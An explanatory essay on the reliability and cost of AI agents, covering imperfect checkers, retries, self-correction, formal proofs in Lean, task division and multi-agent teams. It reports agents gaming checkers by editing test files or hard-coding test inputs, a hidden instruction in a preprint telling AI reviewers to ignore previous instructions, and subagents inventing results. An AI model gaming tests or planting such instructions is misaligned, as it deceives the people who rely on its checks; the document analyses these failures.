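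Brown and colleagues argue that in coding and formal proofs, where a program can verify answers, performance improves directly with coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) disputes this for coding, arguing that incorrect solutions can pass both unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and review by language models. If so, retrying until a solution passes does not guarantee that it is correct.

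### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

The effect of such mistakes follows from Bayes' rule. Let a be the share of attempts that are right, v the share of right attempts that the checker passes, and f the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

a × v / (a × v + (1 − a) × f).

If half of the attempts at each stage of a task are right, and the checker passes all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, 55 attempts in 100 pass. Of those 55, 50 are right, so an accepted attempt is right 91% of the time. In a task with ten such stages, all ten are right only 39% of the time.

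More retries do not raise the 91%. They make it more likely that the agent eventually has an accepted answer, but an answer accepted on a later attempt has passed the same check and is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. The agent averages 1.8 attempts per stage, compared with 2 with a perfect checker, because it sometimes stops at a wrong answer that passes the check.

The table keeps a at one half and assumes that the checker passes all right work.

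| Wrong attempts passed (f) | One accepted stage right | 10 stages | 100 stages | 1,000 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 39% | 0.007% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A wrong answer that passes the check is a fatal error unless something later exposes it. So although checkpoints keep the amount of computation from growing exponentially with the length of the task, the chance of success still falls exponentially. To keep the same success rate, a task ten times as long needs a checker that passes about a tenth as much wrong work. Adding a second check can achieve this if it fails independently of the first, which a rerun of the same test would not. Two independent checks that each pass 10% of wrong answers would together pass 1%.

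The model's accuracy also matters. If only one attempt in ten is right, an answer accepted by the same 10% checker is right 53% of the time. However many times this model retries, it will be less accurate than a model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt.

When some tasks are beyond the model, retries can make the accepted answers less reliable. With the same checker, suppose the model is right on half of its attempts at half of the tasks and never right on the others. After one attempt per task, 77% of accepted answers are right. This falls to 55% after up to ten attempts and to 45% with unlimited retries. The model gets answers accepted early on the tasks it can do, so later acceptances come mostly from tasks it can't do, where every accepted answer is wrong. Unlimited retries raise the share of all tasks with a right answer from 25% to 45%, but they also raise the share with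 an accepted wrong answer from 7.5% to 55%, which is a bad trade wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

### Tests and how wrong work passes them

Checkers differ greatly in how much wrong work they pass. Proof assistants such as Lean are the strictest, since they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Test suites come next, because they are exact, but only for the cases they cover. A second language model can judge work that no test covers, though it may share the first model's errors. A model reviewing its own answer is usually weaker still, as it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Human experts are harder to rank, because they can notice that a model has misunderstood the whole task, which no automatic check is likely to catch, but they are slow and also miss things.

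A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For the plotting bug from *SWE-rebench*, the faulty code would pass a suite that never sets y to 1, and so would any attempted fix that leaves the fault in place.

Tests can also reject correct work. If a hidden test calls a function by a name that isn't in the bug report, a correct fix that uses a different name will fail. When a checker rejects right answers at random, the agent just needs more attempts, but when it rejects every right answer to a step, only wrong answers can pass, and the agent will eventually find one by retrying. In a benchmark, tests that reject correct work make the agent appear less able than it is.

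Some wrong answers pass because the agent has exploited the checker. An agent that can edit the test files may change an expected value so that its faulty code passes, or write code that returns the right result only for the inputs in the tests. Retries favour such exploits on hard tasks. If one attempt in 1,000 solves a task honestly and one in 100 exploits a flaw in the scoring, ten out of eleven accepted solutions will be exploits. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can make exploits more common because an exploit that passes the test receives the same reward as an honest solution. METR uses human reviewers as a second check to catch these runs.

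Hiding instructions in the work being judged is a cruder way to trick a language model that acts as a judge. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how the research sleuth Nick Brown found an instruction hidden in a figure of a preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. It told any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. A biomechanics journal published the paper, and the publisher later retracted it. People hid this instruction, but an agent could also hide one in work that another model will judge.

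### Models that check their own work

In 2023 a popular remedy for errors was self-correction, in which a scaffold shows a model its own answer and asks it to look for mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined self-correction without outside feedback, which they call intrinsic self-correction. They found that models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes performed worse after reviewing their answers.

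A review can lower accuracy even if it repairs a larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones. Suppose it corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that was right 80% of the time is then right 76% of the time, since it loses 8 right answers in 100 and gains 4. If r is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects and d is the share of right answers that it spoils, the review helps only when the original accuracy is below

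r/(r + d).

If the original accuracy is 95%, revision improves accuracy only when r, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is more than 19 times d, the share of correct answers it breaks. Needless changes do more harm when the model is better, because more of its answers are already correct. Outside feedback helps because testing can limit revisions to answers that are wrong. If the test never rejects correct work and the scaffold leaves passing answers alone, d is zero and any repair raises accuracy.

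Since then, reinforcement learning has encouraged models to check their work. When training rewards only a correct final result, catching a mistake before answering makes a reward more likely. Such training may be one reason the Qwen3 models tested by Sinha and colleagues did not follow their earlier mistakes when they reasoned first, though ignoring past errors is easier than finding them.

Research mathematics is a harder test, because a proof can look convincing despite a fatal gap. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems whose solutions they had never published. Systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The systems' confidence therefore did not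 indicate which proofs were correct.

OpenAI also tried the ten problems with a newer internal model. The company said in one statement that five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct and in another that six did, and mathematicians had already found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

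A second batch of problems followed in June. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right. That is a large improvement on two, but the problems were different, and the score does not show whether the model detected which of its proofs had failed. For a scaffold, a model that solves six problems and flags the other four as unsolved is much more useful than one that presents all ten as solved.

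A model that reviews another's work can also reject correct work. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) retells how Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the results that OpenAI released in October. The model dismissed it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. It remains unclear whether the result is wrong, so the model may have caught a real error or raised a false alarm. If models reject correct proofs just because the claims are surprising, they will discard the most valuable work.

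### Formal proof as error correction

A proof assistant removes most of this uncertainty. In Lean, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks each inference. This gives a scaffolded agent something close to the perfect checker in the ten-stage calculation. The agent can divide a proof into smaller results, called lemmas, retry each one until Lean accepts it, and save it. Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs, so wrong answers do not accumulate over many retries, even if the model is rarely right.

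OpenAI's release of ten mathematical results in August 2026 shows how far this can go. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's announcement, the problems had seen no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. The model's write-up was 249 pages long, and all ten proofs came with complete Lean versions. Quartz (2026) notes that the files contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of an unproved step.

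Formal checking need not take longer than the original work. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to company figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, which added about a fifth to the elapsed time. The overhead in money or computing power could be different, since the figures don't include how many copies of the model were running.

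Lean checks only the formal text, which can differ from the version people read. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mismatch would be more serious if the formal statement were easier to prove than the real problem, because Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Somebody who understands the problem has to compare it with the formal statement, although this is far less work than checking a whole proof.

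### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

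A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. Checking the first result in Lean before the model used it elsewhere would almost certainly have kept the error from spreading.

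Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. If OpenAI is right, the company found the error within a day of publication and could presumably have found it before publishing.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. This figure depends on how much of the material people had read, so it is not an error rate. thezvi argues that the model must be good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake but had found few, and because its reasoning shows that a large share of its effort goes into verification. The argument has some force, but thezvi made it soon after the release. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable.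 He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority.

The number of failed attempts gives a better idea of how good the checking must have been. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. thezvi quotes from the prompt, which instructed the model to present a full solution even if a problem was open. The estimates here treat each of the 372 families as one solved problem and count every problem on which the model gave up as a rejection. If 95% of the published results are right, the checking let through about 19 wrong results out of some 3,650 failures, or 0.5%. If only 80% are right, it let through 2% of failures. A process that passed 10% of failures would have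 let through about 365 wrong results, nearly as many as the 372 OpenAI published.

On these assumptions, the checking was far better than in February, when systems presented proofs for all ten First Proof problems and eight failed. The calculation can't separate the contributions of the model's own review, Lean and OpenAI's staff, so it is weak evidence about self-correction alone. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That list would help outsiders estimate how often a wrong proof passes, especially if it included the failed proofs and the reasons for rejecting them.

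The results without Lean proofs need human readers, who cannot check them as fast as the model produces them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and just one formally verified. He warned that mathematicians would need time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming to read even the list of summaries, which is about 40 pages long. Poor writing slows checking further. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

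In late October OpenAI claimed another result, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. The proof is 1,147 pages long. The company has not released it but has given it to a committee of five physicists, who say they want to be convinced it is correct before anyone publishes it.

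## Can open-ended work be divided into small, checkable steps?

Voting works when a program can compare the answers to a step, and retrying works when a checker can judge each stage. Both methods start with a task that somebody has already divided into suitable steps. A short rule divides Towers of Hanoi, and lemmas divide a formal proof. A new product or research question doesn't come already divided, so someone has to divide it first and may do so badly.

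### Execution without insight

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means coming up with ideas, plans and strategies, from execution, which means carrying them out. Most experiments mix the two abilities. To separate them, the researchers gave their million-step system both the steps and the strategy, so their result concerns only execution.

Models could probably have found the strategy for this puzzle themselves, because it is the one they suggest most often when the prompt leaves it out. But the puzzle is also convenient because each call needs only the position of the disks and the previous move, and the strategy determines the right answer to every step in advance. When a project's early results decide what to do next, nobody can list the later steps or their answers beforehand.

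In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide the task themselves. Some agents split a task into two simpler ones and propose a way to combine the results, and others vote on the competing splits. When a piece is small enough, other agents solve it directly, and a last group votes on the combined solutions. Two good plans seldom match word for word, so the voters choose from a short list of candidates. This fails if every candidate is bad, or if most voters prefer the same bad one. The researchers call the results on multiplying long numbers promising, but multiplication is an easy test because schools teach the steps and a calculator can check the product. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided, or would take too much computation to find a way to divide.

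### Errors that no single step contains

Correcting individual steps cannot fix an error in the plan. The strategy in the Tower of Hanoi prompts works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks instead of 20, the same strategy takes 524,287 legal moves and builds the tower on the middle peg instead of the third. The task would fail even if every vote were unanimous and every move followed the rule in the prompt.

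A misread goal is harder to catch than a wrong plan. Suppose the user wanted the tower on the middle peg, but the scaffold's designer wrote "third". A check of the final position would catch a wrong plan but miss this mistake, because the designer based both the steps and the check on the same misreading.

Parts that are each correct on their own can also fail when combined. For example, one agent might write the part of a shop's software that stores prices with tax included, while another writes the part that prints bills and adds the tax. Both parts pass their own tests, but customers pay the tax twice.

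Dividing work more finely makes each step easier but creates more places where parts have to agree. If each of ten parts must agree with all the others, there are 45 pairs, and a 1% chance of a mismatch in each pair leaves a 64% chance that the whole fits together. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs and practically no chance that the whole fits together. If each part has to agree only with the next one in line, as in Towers of Hanoi, 100 parts have 99 joins and fit together 37% of the time. A test of the assembled whole can reveal a mismatch, but by then there is a lot of work to redo.

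An agent can still correct these errors by dropping a bad plan or asking the user what the goal was, but taking more votes on each step will not prompt it to do either. If it starts with a workable plan 70% of the time and never reconsiders, it cannot succeed more than 70% of the time.

### Counting the cost of a division

Computer scientists compare algorithms by how the computation they require grows with the size of the problem. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, propose the same comparison for ways of dividing work among agents. Their unit is one execution of the model, which generates a single token, so a call consists of many executions. They calculate the computation for each execution as the size of the model multiplied by the number of tokens in its input.

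One example is a program with k functions (self-contained pieces of code) of l tokens each, where b of the functions contain one bug each. In the first arrangement, modelled on a human team, a tester reads the whole program and identifies one bug, a repairer rewrites the whole program to fix it, and the two repeat this until no bugs remain. Both receive the full history each time, so by the tenth bug they are reading ten versions of the program. In the second arrangement, the tester reads each function once, and for each bug, the repairer sees and rewrites only the faulty function.

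Take 100 functions of 200 tokens and ten bugs, and leave the size of the model aside. The costs are then:

| | Whole program, full history | One function at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bugs | 1.1 million | 20,000 |
| Fixing the bugs | 22 billion | 400,000 |

The repairs take 55,000 times less work in the second arrangement, and the saving is proportional to b × k². With ten times as many functions and the same number of bugs, the saving would be a hundred times larger.

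The difference would be smaller on a provider's bill, because providers charge for the input once per call, whereas the unit counts the whole input again with every new token. Under the provider's method, the repairs take 1.1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens in the first arrangement, and 2,000 of each in the second. The bill would still fall by a factor of at least 100, entirely because of how the work is divided.

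The second arrangement requires every function to have a short, complete and correct specification. Meyerson and Qiu call this a strong and critical assumption. Whoever wrote those specifications had already supplied most of the insight. If the specifications for storing prices and printing bills treat tax inconsistently, each function can still meet its own specification, and the tester never checks the two together. The wasteful arrangement at least gives the model the whole program.

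Meyerson and Qiu assume a division where one is hard to find, which they call an oracle decomposition, and work out how much computation it would save. They list automatic decomposition among the problems still to solve. They think most existing methods rely on a model's intuitive first attempt, and that if a model does the dividing, the computation it uses should count toward the total. Their debugging example also assumes that every agent does its job reliably. They write that adding error correction to the analysis would require agents whose errors are decorrelated, meaning that the agents tend not to fail in the same places, and that how to build such agents is another open problem.

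### One agent or several?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents divide the work themselves. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

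Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and reviews the results. Members of a decentralised team debate one another, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between members. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
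|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial questions divide well. One agent can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. Planning in Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks, does not divide well. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three turns. In the centralised team, the coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

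Part of the damage comes from the experiment's design. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between agents left fewer tokens for reasoning. Teams might have done better with a larger budget, but they would also have used more tokens. The researchers estimate that teams already used between 1.6 times (independent) and 6.2 times (hybrid) as many tokens as a single agent at the same level of performance.

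Across all tasks and arrangements, adding agents lowered the success rate by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied enormously. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back, although it explained less than half of the variation in success rates. The small differences on software repair mean little, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

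Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on token counts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent already failed on about half of the tasks. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On the first four sets of tasks in the table, for instance, independent agents failed 63% of the time and a single agent 53%.

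A coordinator that reviews the work seems to stop some errors, since centralised teams beat independent agents on every set of tasks except the command-line ones. But error amplification did not help predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination. Wasted effort explained the results better than the spread of errors did.

Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month* popularized the observation that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in teams of agents that develop applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again as coordination took up more of the work. Total token use kept rising as agents joined, and beyond about eight agents it grew faster than the team.

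### Does a fresh agent start at greater risk?

Hamilton's falling hazard is also the basis for a mathematical argument against dividing long plans. If an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked without failing, it is most likely to fail in its first hours. A project handed from one agent to another would go through those hours again at every handover.

Take a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a κ of 0.7 and a plan that would take a person 160 hours. On Hamilton's curve, a single agent completes the plan 16% of the time. Divide it into ten pieces of 16 hours, each for a fresh agent, and each piece succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time. In general, if one agent succeeds with probability S, then n fresh agents working on equal pieces succeed with probability

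S^(n^(1 − κ)).

If the hazard is constant, κ and the exponent are both 1, and dividing the plan doesn't change the chance of success. With a κ of 0.7 and ten pieces, the exponent is about 2, so dividing the plan lowers the chance of success to roughly its square. A single agent that tries the whole plan ten times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

That last comparison is unfair to the divided plan, because it gives the single agent ten attempts and each fresh agent only one. If a perfect check follows every piece and an agent can retry a piece until it passes, ten pieces take about 230 agent-hours on average. The single agent, checked only at the end, needs about six attempts at the whole plan, or 1,000 agent-hours. Even if fresh agents start at greater risk, division takes less than a quarter of the agent-hours as long as someone can check the pieces. Without such checks, the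 argument against division holds under its own assumptions.

But those assumptions may be wrong. The hazard can appear to fall merely because some tasks are harder than others. In the example from the section on time horizons, with half-lives of 1 hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones, the agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour ones. Sixteen fresh agents with an hour each would also complete 25% of the 16-hour tasks, the same as a single agent, because the pieces of an easy project are all easy and a new agent faces the same constant hazard as the old one. Taking the falling hazard at face value would lead someone to expect a success rate of 0.73¹⁶, or less than 1%.

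If an agent becomes less likely to fail as it learns about a project, replacing it with a fresh agent loses that knowledge, though good notes might preserve part of it. A fresh start can also help. Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes when their history contains mistakes, and a new agent need not see that history. Researchers could test which effect is larger by interrupting many runs of the same project halfway, then letting either the original agent or a fresh one with the original's notes finish the work.

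### Good engineering, rejected research

Agents have done well on long tasks with built-in checks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) follows an experiment by some of the same researchers in which an agent built and shipped an iPhone app by itself. Agents have also outperformed human experts on AI research problems scored by a fixed measure, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Each trial produces a number, so the agent never has to judge whether it is making progress.

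Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without such a number. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far they can be controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate funds for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

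The agents did the engineering without help, except that the researchers patched one fault in the scaffold. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents also corrected errors within steps. Five times a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent, which had been told to double-check, found the problem before the final draft.

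Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, a lack of new ideas, and writing that was nearly impossible to follow. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

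These were mostly planning errors. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but discarded them after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and did not change direction for the remaining time, more than four days. An experiment can be carried out correctly and still be too small to show whether an idea works. Suppose two of six ideas would work, and a quick test detects a working idea 30% of the time. An agent that drops every idea that fails its test will discard both good ones 49% of the time. With a larger test that detects 80% of working ideas, it would discard both 4% of the time.

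The second agent also changed the goal. When its detectors failed, it wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. The task required it to submit something, which may have contributed to this change.

The agents failed despite being warned. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The AI reviewer may be less useful than its record suggests, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have made the same recommendations.

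In the retry calculations, a failed check leads to a new attempt at the same stage. Retrying makes sense when the attempt was unlucky, but these agents needed to go back several stages and choose a different approach. They could have started subagents with no memory of the failed work, but rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about why. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief.

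Two questions and five runs, two of them pilots, are a small basis for general conclusions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so the experiment does not show how much they would have achieved. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

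More money would probably not have saved the two papers, since both agents finished with over half of their budget for model calls unspent. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, did use up the $3,000, in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It found a dataset whose character had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

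## What reliability costs in money, compute and time

A buyer who wants a more reliable agent can pay for a better model, longer reasoning, more samples, automatic checks or human supervision. Some of these are one-time costs, while others recur with every task.

| Way to buy reliability | How the cost grows | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | With the size of the training run | The developer, once, with every later user sharing the cost |
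| Longer reasoning | With the number of tokens generated | The user, on every task |
| More samples and votes | Slightly faster than the number of steps, if errors are independent | The user, on every task |
| Automatic checks | With the number of checks and the amount of work each one covers | Whoever builds the check, once, then the user on every run |
| Human review | With the reviewer's hours | The user, on every task |

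Suppose a developer spends an extra $100 million on training, and the new model then needs $1 less reasoning per task. The developer recovers the investment after 100 million tasks. Relying on longer reasoning instead requires no upfront investment, but it adds $1 to the cost of every task.

Training and reasoning are hard to separate in practice. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning improves models largely by helping them make good use of longer outputs. A developer that pays for this training gets a model that can do harder tasks but uses more tokens on them.

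Ord also estimated how much training it takes to replace reasoning, using two charts from OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Training had roughly half the effect, so matching the gain from reasoning would take 10,000 times as much training (100 × 100). Epoch AI doubts this figure because the charts have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and because a better training algorithm can more than double the slope of the training curve.

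A test suite takes a programmer time to write but costs very little to run, so it is the best value in the table for anyone who will use it often. On an unfamiliar project, someone has to write new tests first. Human review is the only item whose cost depends mainly on wages, so cheaper tokens do little to reduce it.

### Delay

Spending more money speeds up the work only when parts of it can run in parallel. The votes on one step can run together, but the next step has to wait for their result. If each round of voting took five seconds, the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved would take about 61 days, and extra votes in each round would not shorten that. Longer reasoning would increase it, because a model takes about ten times as long to generate ten times as many tokens.

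Whole attempts can also run in parallel, but this wastes some of them. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task and a checker detects success. If the agent tries up to four times in a row, stopping when it succeeds, it averages 1.9 attempts. Four simultaneous attempts have the same 94% chance of at least one success, but the user pays for all four.

Human review can cause the longest waits. If an agent stops for review after every hour of a 40-hour project, and the reviewer takes two hours to reply each time, the agent spends 80 hours waiting.

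### Ord's hourly costs

In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of running agents was rising faster than their time horizons. He wrote that over the seven years of METR's trend, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, although large efficiency gains had offset part of this. If the tasks an agent can do become three times longer each year and cost three times as much, the agent's price relative to a person's stays the same. If the cost rises faster, METR's trend increasingly describes what is possible at a price few people would pay.

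Ord measures hourly cost as the price of one attempt at a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a person. This number can't be calculated from METR's total spending, because METR wants each model's best performance and keeps spending until the results stop improving, sometimes going far beyond that point. In a July note, METR (2026) describes this approach as roughly equivalent to reporting a score at the highest reasonable level of spending. The note also describes the alternative of fixing a score and reporting the least spending that reaches it.

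Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows each model's time horizon rising with spending and then levelling off. On each curve he marked the "sweet spot", where the agent costs the least per hour's worth of human work. He also read off costs for longer tasks. On the same chart, a professional programmer costs about $120 an hour, whatever the length of the task.

| Agent | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
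|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (at its sweet spot) | $13 (where its final plateau begins) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (at its sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

The price of an attempt rises steeply as a model approaches its limit. A two-hour task is 2.7 times as long as a 45-minute one, but it cost GPT-5 about 25 times as much to attempt. These prices also exclude the cost of retrying after a failure. At its 50% horizon, o3 would need two attempts on average, costing $1,050 in total, to complete a task that a person could do for $180.

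Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would lag further and further behind METR's trend.

One chart is limited evidence for that conclusion. Ord had only a small selection of models and did not plot hourly cost against release date. The prices for OpenAI's models appear to have been estimates based on the older o1, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. Some curves also turned upwards at the end because certain models do not submit an answer until they have nearly used up their budget, which makes it hard to tell where progress stopped.

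METR's scaffold may account for part of the increase. If a scaffold resends a growing history with each call, later calls cost more even if the model is just as efficient. A scaffold that kept better notes or gave routine work to a cheaper model could produce a different curve from the same models.

Epoch AI objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best available at release, so his comparison misses how much cheaper the same capability later became. It also credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that even launch prices need to be compared with the cost of human labor. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a task ten times as long costs more in total but the same per hour.

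### When an agent costs more than a person

*The Half-Life Tax* is an online calculator that turns the argument about cost into an adjustable model. By default, it assumes that a call costs $0.22, that an agent makes 80 calls for each hour of human work, and that the agent's 50% horizon is five hours. An attempt therefore costs $17.60 per hour of task length. In the model, a person costs $150 an hour and always succeeds.

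With a constant hazard, an agent needs an average of 2^(t/5) attempts to complete a task of t hours. The two costs are

agent: 17.60 × t × 2^(t/5)

person: 150 × t.

The agent and the person cost the same when 2^(t/5) equals 150/17.60, or about 8.5, which gives a task length of 15.5 hours. At that length the agent succeeds in about one attempt in eight or nine. On longer tasks the person is cheaper, and the ratio of the agent's cost to the person's grows exponentially with task length.

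With a falling hazard (a κ of 0.7, the calculator's default for Hamilton's curve), the crossing point moves to about 25 hours, and the agent is cheaper than the person on shorter tasks. The agent's cost still rises faster than the person's, but much less steeply than before.

Regular checkpoints change the result far more. Suppose a person spends 12 minutes reviewing each hour of work and never misses a failure, and the agent saves its progress after each successful review. With a constant hazard, an hour of finished work then costs about $55, including the reviewer's wages and failed attempts. The table compares the costs of one success.

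| Task length | Agent, constant hazard, one free check at the end | Agent, κ = 0.7, one free check at the end | Agent, constant hazard, human review every hour | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $427 | $369 | $437 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | $2,588 | $1,346 | $875 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | $180,000 | $13,700 | $2,190 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | $92 million | $176,000 | $4,370 | $12,000 |

With hourly reviews, the agent is cheaper than the person on tasks of any length, because both costs grow in proportion to the length of the task. If reviewing takes a fifth as long as the work would take a person, the agent stays cheaper as long as reviews are no more than 8.3 hours apart. With a single review at the end, it is therefore cheaper only on tasks shorter than 8.3 hours.

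As with any checkpoints, each review must cover only new work, and the agent must be able to restore its progress. The reviewer must also be able to judge an unfinished project, which is hard. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions, the damage came from early decisions to abandon an idea. An hourly review would have helped only if the reviewer had recognised those decisions as mistakes.

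Even if model calls were free, an agent could cost more than a person on work that only a person can check at the end. If reviewing each attempt took a fifth as long as the task, the agent would be more expensive for tasks longer than about 12 hours under a constant hazard, or 17 hours with a κ of 0.7, because the reviewer would spend too much time on failed attempts.

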